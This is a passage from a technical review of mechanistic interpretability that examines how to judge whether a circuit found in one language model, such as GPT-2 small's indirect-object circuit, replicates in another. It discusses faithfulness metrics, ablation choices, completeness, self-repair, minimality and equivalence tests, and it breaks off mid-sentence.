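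In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a different explanation for networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. They argued that the networks break the problem down using subgroups, which are smaller sets of permutations closed under composition, and the cosets that each subgroup defines. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. Finding where the combined permutation sends object 1 narrows 120 possible answers to 24, and other cosets narrow them further. They wrote that the earlier paper "alleges to find a different algorithm for this same problem".

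The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of matrices, and the more important set has 16 entries per permutation. Each entry is a weighted sum of yes-or-no facts such as "this permutation sends object 1 to place 3", and each fact identifies a coset. Conversely, the 16 entries and a constant are enough to recover all the facts. Finding these quantities in a network's activations therefore supports both accounts equally. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to examine how the network combines the quantities.

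*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later concluded that both accounts had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and proposed an explanation that unified the two. It tested this explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum level of performance without running the network on every input. The proofs strongly supported the explanation for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which they failed did not fit it. So even for one simple task, confirming an algorithm in some networks doesn't establish that other networks use it.

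Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for shared auditing standards. They say both teams were partly right, but that differences in method made their conclusions impossible to compare. The same could easily happen in a replication. If one team described the source model in terms of matrices and another described the target in terms of cosets, they might report a failed replication even though the two networks work identically. Researchers should therefore describe and test both models in the same way.

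### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They call an explanation of a model's algorithm an interpretation, and a model that fits the explanation an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

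Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate a sample by altering parts of a model that do not affect the task. They then compare the models' internal activations. The distance between two models is the error that remains after the best linear translation of one model's activations into the other's, taking whichever direction is worse. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Set a counter, s, to zero.
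2. Draw two variants of the first model (h₁ and h₁*) and two of the second (h₂ and h₂*).
3. Add 1 to s if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂.
4. Add 1 to s if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been n rounds.
6. Return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss. Ten rounds then add about 5 to s for each model, or 10 in total, so s/n is about 1 and the score is about 1. If each model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, ten rounds add 20, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

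The final formula can give a perfect score of 1 to two sets of variants that are easy to tell apart. This happens when the first model's variants lie close together and the second's are scattered widely around them. Step 3 then adds 1 in every round and step 4 never does, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the difference.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of detail has to be fixed in advance. If any level is allowed, two models that give the same outputs always share the trivial interpretation that maps inputs directly to outputs. In Congruity, the researcher sets the level by choosing which alterations count as harmless.

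Another of their results limits how far apart two interpretations can be:

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of the first's implementations + spread of the second's + distance between activations + error terms

Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if the error terms are small and the spread among each interpretation's implementations is small. A very general interpretation has many different implementations, so its spread is large and the guarantee is weak.

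### Calibration on models with known algorithms

To check the method, Sun and Toneva needed models whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

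They hard-coded each procedure as a transformer and trained 100 variants of each to keep the same internal steps. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight heads, and all were at least 96% accurate.

Models that used the same procedure had high Congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. If the 0.43 includes each sorting procedure's comparison with itself, and those comparisons scored about 1, the average between different sorting procedures would be about 0.24. Either way, Congruity clearly distinguished sorting from counting, and related procedures received intermediate scores.

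### The result on indirect object identification

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, with 10 variants per model and 200 sentences. They made each variant by replacing the outputs of heads outside the published circuit with outputs from a prompt in which the two names were swapped.

| Comparison | Average Congruity |
|---|---|
| Within the two model families | 0.73 and 0.92 |
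| Between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 |

Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are equivalent on this task, so explaining the smaller model would be enough. That would save a lot of work if it held generally. They treat the low score between families as correct because earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia.

Those studies do not divide the models cleanly by family. GPT-2 medium's copy-suppression head is like Pythia's, not GPT-2 small's, and Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the larger Pythia models but not in Pythia-160M. If these differences affect the scores, some scores within families should be lower. If they don't, the low score between families is harder to explain.

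Two pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, also scored higher than Sun and Toneva expected. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name-mover heads in these pairs may have similar representations, but they did not test this. The shared type of copy-suppression head might help explain the first pair's score, but not the second's.

The method also relies on the published circuits to identify heads it can safely alter. Sun and Toneva reply that it needs only a list of individually unimportant components, which is easier to find than a full circuit. But a backup head can look unimportant when tested alone. If the list includes backup heads, the variants differ from the original in heads the model would use if others were damaged, and Congruity would treat that difference as irrelevant.

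The calibration does not validate this way of making variants either. For the permutation task, Sun and Toneva trained new models of many sizes for each procedure, but they made each language-model variant by replacing some head outputs in the same trained model.

Linear distance may also reflect differences other than the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text with different tokenizers, so their activations could be hard to translate into each other linearly even if both ran the same algorithm. A more flexible translation would bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. In this experiment, the supposed difference in algorithm coincides exactly with the difference in model family, so the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. A useful control would be to compute the same scores on sentences unrelated to indirect objects. If they were still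 high within families and low between them, Congruity would be measuring the general similarity of models in the same family, and the 0.13 would be weak evidence about the circuit.

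## How much of the behaviour the circuit must reproduce

A target model could contain a circuit that has the source circuit's roles, wiring and algorithm but accounts for only a small part of the behaviour. Researchers therefore also measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the task and compare its performance with the intact model's.

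### Faithfulness and its baseline

Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% figure for GPT-2 small's circuit by comparing average logit differences. The circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%.

This calculation treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. Many later studies instead subtract a baseline, the score of the model with every component ablated:

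faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated baseline) / (full model score − ablated baseline)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated model. The value can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The baseline depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 3.1. If the replacements come from prompts about three unrelated people, they favour neither name, so the baseline is about 0 and the faithfulness is 3.1/4.0, or 0.78. If they come from prompts in which the two people have swapped roles, the ablated model favours the wrong name as strongly as the full model favours the right one, so the baseline is −4.0 and the faithfulness is 7.1/8.0, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.85, the circuit fails in the first case and passes in the second, although its score is 0.9 below the full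 model's in both.

This example keeps the circuit's score fixed to isolate the effect of the baseline. In practice that score would change too, because heads in the circuit take input from the ablated components. So if two teams tested the source and target with different replacements, they could report a difference between the models that came only from their methods.

Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline, but theirs was presumably close to zero because they replaced ablated outputs with averages over prompts containing three random names. Subtracting it would hardly change the 87%.

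Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of about 13 heads, without the negative or backup name-mover heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, probably because it lacks the negative heads, which lower the right name's score. A test of faithfulness alone would rank the less complete circuit higher, so they added a separate test of completeness.

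### Sensitivity to the ablation method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the ablation method on the GPT-2 small circuit.

| Change to the method | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole components | much higher |
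| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
| Ablate circuit heads only outside the circuit's components, ignoring token positions | lower |
| Compute the average replacement from more prompts | higher |
| Test on prompts that name the subject first | higher than on prompts that name the indirect object first |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | much higher |

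Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The method that best fits the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it ablates particular connections at particular tokens. Its median score was well over 100%.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 5 and 2. Both average 3.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing the circuit's value by the model's on each prompt gives 83% and 200%, which average 142%. Neither figure shows that the circuit was off by one point on each prompt.

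Such errors were common in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name and the denominator is therefore close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case performance as well as the average. In a replication, reporting both would show whether the target's circuit works on most prompts or only has errors that cancel out.

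The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changed nothing, so the connection did not belong in the circuit under that ablation, but it did belong under zero ablation, which destroyed the position information. Three discovery methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit in this model and one other, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation.

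Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a claim about what makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, whereas mean ablation suits a claim about what makes it output one name rather than another. A cross-model study should therefore use the same kind of ablation in both models and state which claim it is testing.

### Shared components are a poor substitute

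Some researchers have judged a discovered circuit by how many components it shares with a published one, which avoids these choices. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested whether this works in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks.

Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across all pairs of tasks (r = 0.86 for shared components), partly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks. At moderate overlap, the Jaccard index predicted little about faithfulness. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had an index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2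 on the category task. The category circuit probably did better partly because it was much larger. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

It also matters which connections two circuits share. One fast discovery method produced circuits for subject-verb agreement that reproduced none of the behaviour until they included about 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The other methods avoided this by prioritising the connection from the input to the first MLP block. A circuit that overlapped heavily with the right one but lacked that connection could reproduce none of the behaviour.

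These comparisons are between tasks in one model. Overlap should be an even weaker guide between models, because the researcher must first decide which components correspond.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, because a circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% faithfulness with 1 to 2% of the model's connections. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing a single cutoff. They use a discovery method to build circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the connections, and plot normalised faithfulness against size. Two measures summarise the curve:

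- The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that help with the task.
- The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, so it penalises circuits that outperform the full model as well as those that fall short.

The distance is the better measure for a replication. A circuit that omits negative name-mover heads may outperform the full model without describing it better. For the same reason, a faithfulness threshold should have an upper limit.

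On indirect object identification in four models, random circuits had distances of 0.69 to 0.75, while circuits found by one of the best methods had distances of 0.00 to 0.04. The best method varied by model. Measuring each connection's effect directly gave the lowest distance in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one in Qwen2.5 0.5B (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method, which is slow, may have done worse because it was run on fewer examples. A researcher who used it on both models might conclude that Qwen had no comparable circuit, when the search method was the problem.

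The distance also gives little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 10% of the connections occupy only a tenth of the horizontal axis. Suppose a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and everything from 5% upwards. Its distance would be about 0.035, close to the 0.03 that several methods achieved in GPT-2 small, even though it failed at the sizes that Hanna and colleagues wanted. Mueller and colleagues designed the measure to compare discovery methods, not individual circuits. In a replication, it is more informative to report the whole curve, or at least the faithfulness at the source circuit's size (as a share of all connections).

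### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Of two circuits the same size, the one with higher faithfulness may not be the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's probabilities for possible answers matched the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid answer. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure.

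The circuits came from four automatic methods. EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. ACDC tests connections one at a time, working back from the output, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds on four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of pairs misranked, and the brackets give the average loss in percentage points. The columns show what the researchers substituted for the activations outside the circuit when they measured faithfulness.

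| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

When the activations came from other prompts, which is the usual method, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would get about half of the pairs wrong, so the score is informative. The average loss was also only one or two prompts in 100, and some of the wrong choices could be due to chance.

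Zero ablation gave much more serious errors in one of the small models that other researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. Geng and colleagues swapped some of the circuit's connections for others and compared each altered version with the original. Faithfulness misranked 72% of these pairs, with an average loss of 61 points.

Changing how faithfulness is calculated does not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also scored the automatically discovered circuits by logit difference and by difference in probability. The worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the four published tasks.

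They attribute much of the misranking to context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs that they would not receive in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it happens to work with the altered inputs, and a better one can score badly because it depends on a signal the ablation has removed.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged, restored the intact model's activations on some connections outside them, and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair and counted a success only if a selection that worked on the first set of prompts also worked on the second. They succeeded for 96 of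 the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced activations contributed to the wrong rankings in these cases. However, 50 attempts give many chances to find a selection that works, and the restored activations may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new way to score circuits.

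Their measure of behaviour is also an intervention. Running a circuit alone requires replacing the input it would get from the rest of the model, so they fed it activations from other prompts and measured its answers. A "worse" circuit is one that does worse under that particular ablation, and context distortion could affect this measure too. The results are a reason not to choose between two candidate circuits over a few points of faithfulness, though they don't show that faithfulness is useless. A replication should also report how often the circuit gives the full model's answer, and whether its conclusion holds under more than one kind of replacement.

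### Setting a threshold for the target model

No threshold is generally accepted. Mueller and colleagues describe the metrics for evaluating circuits as "largely not standardized". The 87% for GPT-2 small was a result rather than a required minimum, and the 85% that Hanna and colleagues used was a working target. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that researchers generally look for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% or more. These figures help researchers decide when a circuit in one model is large enough, which is a different question from whether it replicates in another model.

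A researcher can set a threshold for the target in at least four ways. Suppose the source circuit has a faithfulness of 0.87. The researcher builds the target's circuit from heads that pass the tests for each role, and it scores 0.80. Of 50 random circuits of the same size, none scores above 0.10, and the best circuit of that size found by search scores 0.93. The researcher allows a margin of 0.10 where a threshold needs one.

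| Threshold | Value | Verdict on 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 0.85 | fail |
| The source's score, less the margin | 0.77 | pass |
| The highest score of the random circuits | 0.10 | pass |
| The best circuit found in the target, less the margin | 0.83 | fail |

A fixed threshold is easy to set in advance, but its strictness depends on the ablation, the baseline and the circuit's size, so a threshold of 0.85 is not equally strict in two studies that differ in these respects.

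Comparing the target with the source avoids much of this problem, if the researcher tests both models the same way. But a poor source circuit sets a low standard. Geng and colleagues found that a published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the full model's answer on only 34% of prompts. Three of the four automatic methods produced circuits of the same size that did better on average. A target that came within ten points of that circuit would have replicated very little, so the source circuit should also have to meet a minimum standard.

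The margin also needs a justification. It is better to base it on how large a loss would matter for the intended use, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. A margin based on how much scores vary by chance would be wide in a study with few prompts, which would make the test easy to pass. In the example, the target falls 0.07 short of the source. With a margin of 0.10, the target passes if the 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.05 to 0.09, but the result is inconclusive if the interval is 0.01 to 0.13.

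At a minimum, a circuit should be more faithful than random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) formalises this by testing whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. With a 90% threshold, even if the circuit is more faithful than every random circuit sampled, the researcher needs at least 29 samples to reach the usual 5% significance level, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05.

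Beating a small random circuit is usually too easy to prove much. The random circuits that Mueller and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.75, the score circuits would get if they recovered none of the model's behaviour until they contained more than half of its connections. Shi and colleagues point out that the choice of random circuits determines how hard the test is. A researcher could make it harder by drawing only layer-matched circuits with unbroken paths from input to output.

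Shi and colleagues also propose a much stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on any given prompt. The GPT-2 small circuit failed it, as did three other circuits found in trained models. The only two circuits that passed had been hard-coded into their models. The test is unsuitable as the only criterion for a replication because it counts which of the two does better but not by how much. A circuit that fell 0.01 short on every prompt would fail, while one that was three points too high on half the prompts and three points too low on the rest would pass.

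The best circuit in the target shows how much of the behaviour a circuit of that size could reproduce. If the best possible score is 0.82, a score of 0.80 is excellent, but if the best is 0.93, the same score suggests that the target relies on something the source's roles don't cover. However, the search for the best circuit may miss it, and may itself use faithfulness to choose between candidates.

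This standard is also demanding. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* applied a similar standard within single models, using pairs of variants of the same task, such as prompts with two people and prompts with three. It tested each variant's circuit on the other variant and compared it with the circuit discovered there. A circuit failed only if it fell short by more than the variation expected by chance, which the study estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, and for indirect object identification only 3 of 21. If circuits often fail this test when the wording changes within one model, failing it in a second model is weak evidence that the two models work differently.

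Comparison with the source is therefore the most suitable main criterion. Random circuits set the minimum, and the best circuit provides context. The invented target passes by that standard, but the gap of 0.13 between it and the best circuit needs investigating.

### Why a rediscovered circuit can score high

In the example, the researcher chose the target's heads by their roles before measuring faithfulness. Rerunning a discovery method on the target does not check the heads' roles, and the search typically adds connections until the faithfulness score reaches the desired level. A high score from such a search is therefore evidence that part of the target can perform the task alone, but not that this part resembles the source circuit.

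*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* showed that a high score can reveal little about the mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it found one circuit for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box. Each worked poorly on the other's task: the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A third circuit, found using an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit.

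This third circuit mostly combined the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only its faithfulness could have taken it for a single mechanism that handles both tasks.

The same thing could happen with indirect object identification. A search on a target model might return a circuit that detects the repeated name one way for some prompts and another way for the rest, but could still reach 0.87. Only the tests for roles and connections could show whether this circuit matches the one in GPT-2 small.

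## Whether anything is missing, superfluous or shared with other tasks

A circuit can be highly faithful and still describe the model badly. It may omit backup routes that the model uses when others fail, include components that contribute nothing, or consist mostly of components that the model needs for every task. Any of these faults can create a false match between two models or hide a real one.

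### Completeness and redundant heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, both copy the right name to the output. The logit difference is 3 if either head is working and 0 if neither is. A circuit that contains only A scores 3, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But ablating A reduces the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's at 3.

Wang and colleagues based their completeness criterion on this kind of case. If C is the circuit, M the full model and F the average logit difference, the circuit is complete if the following score is small for every subset K of its components:

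incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

| Heads removed (K) | Circuit with only A | Circuit with A and B | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | not applicable | 0 | 0 |

When K is empty, the score is the difference between the circuit and the intact model. The other subsets test whether the two stay similar when damaged in the same way.

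The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues drew ten at random, removed all the heads of one role at a time, and ran a greedy search that built up a subset head by head. The random subsets and the whole roles gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

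One of these subsets contained two of the three name-mover heads, two of the four induction heads and one of the two previous-token heads. A random subset has a 1 in 32 chance of including all five heads, so ten random subsets would all miss this combination about 73% of the time. Removing whole roles would never produce it. The mixture of roles also makes it hard to say what the circuit lacks, and Wang and colleagues left that question open.

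The greedy search was not a good way to compare circuits. Removing random subsets of heads, or all the heads in a role, clearly showed that the smaller circuit, without negative or backup name-mover heads, was less complete than the 26-head one, but under the greedy search both had similarly large incompleteness scores. The description of the search is also inconsistent. In the text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. Anyone who reuses the search should state which version they ran.

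### Self-repair can hide a role

The backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout.

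*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two mechanisms of self-repair in indirect object identification. The name-mover heads' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the indirect object, so without that output the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. The same output normally makes the negative heads attend more to the indirect object, so without it they attend to the name less and suppress it less. Both changes raise the correct name's score.

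Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

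Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation rather than to other heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the amplification is 2%, the remaining components gain about 0.3, which would account for all the self-repair in the example. The same 2% would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, so this kind of self-repair should matter less in studies that measure the difference between two names.

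Self-repair can make a target model appear to lack a role. Suppose the name-mover heads contribute 2 points to the logit difference in both models. In the source, backup heads restore 10% of the loss, so ablating the name-mover heads lowers the difference by 1.8. In the target, backup heads restore 95%, so the difference falls by only 0.1. A researcher who required a fall of at least 0.5 would wrongly report that the target has no name-mover heads. Self-repair may also explain why Xu labeled Pythia's name-mover heads a mere correlate.

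To avoid the mistake, researchers can measure the heads' direct effect on the output in both models. They can also repeat path patching after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues did, to find heads that have taken over, and then ablate these together with the original heads. S-inhibition heads act mainly through other heads, so their direct effect on the output is uninformative. Researchers can instead measure how much they change the name-mover heads' attention.

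### Why discovery methods miss redundant parts

Most discovery methods use noising, which replaces activations in a normal run with ones from another prompt. Denoising restores normal activations in a run on the other prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that each approach misses some components, depending on how the components combine.

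| How A and B combine | Noising one at a time | Denoising one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | neither has an effect | each has an effect |
| Both are needed (AND) | each has an effect | neither has an effect |
| Their contributions add up | each has an effect | each has an effect |

When two heads are redundant, a noising method that removes components during its search, such as ACDC, discards the first head it tests and keeps the second. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a method that estimates all effects at once from gradients, such as EAP, finds neither head.

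A circuit search that keeps only one of two redundant routes could create a false difference between two models. If GPT-2 small and a target model had the same two fully redundant routes for detecting the repeated name, the search might keep one route in GPT-2 small and the other in the target. The resulting circuits would then have different wiring even though the models work identically.

Chen and colleagues recommend searching with both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND combinations, those found only by denoising belong to OR combinations, and those found by both are additive. The two searches must be equally strict, or additive connections will end up in the wrong category. Backup heads don't fit the scheme perfectly, because self-repair is usually partial.

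### How large a gap counts as failure

There is no agreed threshold for calling a circuit complete. Wang and colleagues say only that the incompleteness score should be small. The largest score found also depends on how thoroughly a researcher searches, so a circuit can look more complete because fewer subsets were tested. Shi and colleagues add that the criterion has no reference distribution for judging whether a score is large enough to be significant.

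Researchers disagree on what to measure. Chen and colleagues consider samples of K unreliable, so they follow other studies in removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how much performance drops. A circuit with only head A fails this test, because B keeps the model working. But this test alone is too easy to pass. Ablating GPT-2 small's first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference, so a circuit consisting of only that block would count as complete. Wang and colleagues' criterion would reject it if the block could not do the task by itself.

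It makes sense to judge a replication by whole roles, because researchers can interpret them and remove them in both models. A role would fail if removing it widened the gap between circuit and model by more than a margin set in advance. In the invented example below, the full target model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the margin is 10% of that.

| Removed from both | Circuit | Full model | Gap as a share of 4.0 |
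|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.2 | 4.0 | 20% |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% |
| name-mover heads | 0.4 | 3.6 | 80% |
| name-mover heads, after adding backup heads to the circuit | 2.8 | 3.6 | 20% |

The first circuit fails because it lacks one of the model's ways of copying names. Adding the backup heads fixes this. The 10% margin is as arbitrary as the one for faithfulness and needs the same kind of justification.

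The researcher should also run a greedy search with the same number of steps in both models and report the largest gap in each. Failing the target for a large gap on this test alone would be unreasonable, since the circuit in GPT-2 small has a gap of 87%. But if the source circuit is incomplete, a successful replication shows only that the target shares the known part of the mechanism.

### Minimality

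A circuit that includes the whole model leaves nothing out, so completeness needs a counterpart. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K of other components in the circuit for which this score is high:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K allows for redundancy. In the circuit with heads A and B, removing B alone changes nothing, but removing B after A lowers the score from 3 to 0. Both heads therefore belong in the circuit.

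In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a set K for each of the 26 heads that gave a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the scores varied widely. With the other two duplicate-token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the original. For backup head 9.0, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. Because K was chosen separately for each head, even an irrelevant head might reach 1% if enough sets were tried. Trying the same number of sets on random heads from outside the circuit would show how easily that happens.

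The score does not reflect the direction of the change. With the other two name-mover heads already removed, removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet this counts as evidence that the head is needed. Reporting the sign would be clearer, especially when comparing with a model whose negative heads behave differently.

### Which published circuits pass statistical tests

Shi and colleagues proposed tests that do not require a search over subsets. Besides the equivalence test, in which the circuit and the model should outperform each other equally often, they include:

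- **Independence.** After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it. Otherwise, something outside the circuit still carries relevant information.
- **Minimality.** The researcher adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much difference it makes to remove a connection from them. If removing one of the circuit's own connections matters no more than this, that connection is unnecessary.
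- **Partial necessity.** Ablating the circuit should do more damage than ablating most random circuits of the same size.

They applied the first three tests to six circuits and reported partial necessity for the four found in trained models. The last column compares each circuit with random circuits drawn from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
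|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (hard-coded) | pass | pass | pass | not reported |
| Computing a proportion (hard-coded) | pass | pass | pass | not reported |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail | pass |

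The partial necessity results depend on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues ablated by substituting activations from another prompt, ablating the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating just the circuit, for both greater-than and indirect object identification. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

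Failing the independence test may not be serious either. If both the intact and the ablated model give higher scores to common names, their scores will be related even if the ablated model cannot do the task. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not show a difference, so passing is easier with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault. A replication should therefore use the same number of prompts in both models.

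Shi and colleagues tested minimality and found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making the circuits less faithful. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result because the two tests treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues remove a connection while everything else in the circuit still works, so a backup route can look unnecessary. Including backup routes, as completeness requires, therefore makes their minimality test harder to pass. Someone who prunes the target's circuit with this test before comparing it with GPT-2 small's could delete the backup heads and then report them as missing.

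### Circuits for different tasks share many components

A circuit with nothing missing or superfluous may still not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: indirect object identification, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

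For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's units and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this separately for individual MLP neurons and for attention heads and MLP blocks, which they call components. They used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient calculation.

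Their measure of consistency, reuse, is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. Their measure of specificity compares the effects of ablating different circuits:

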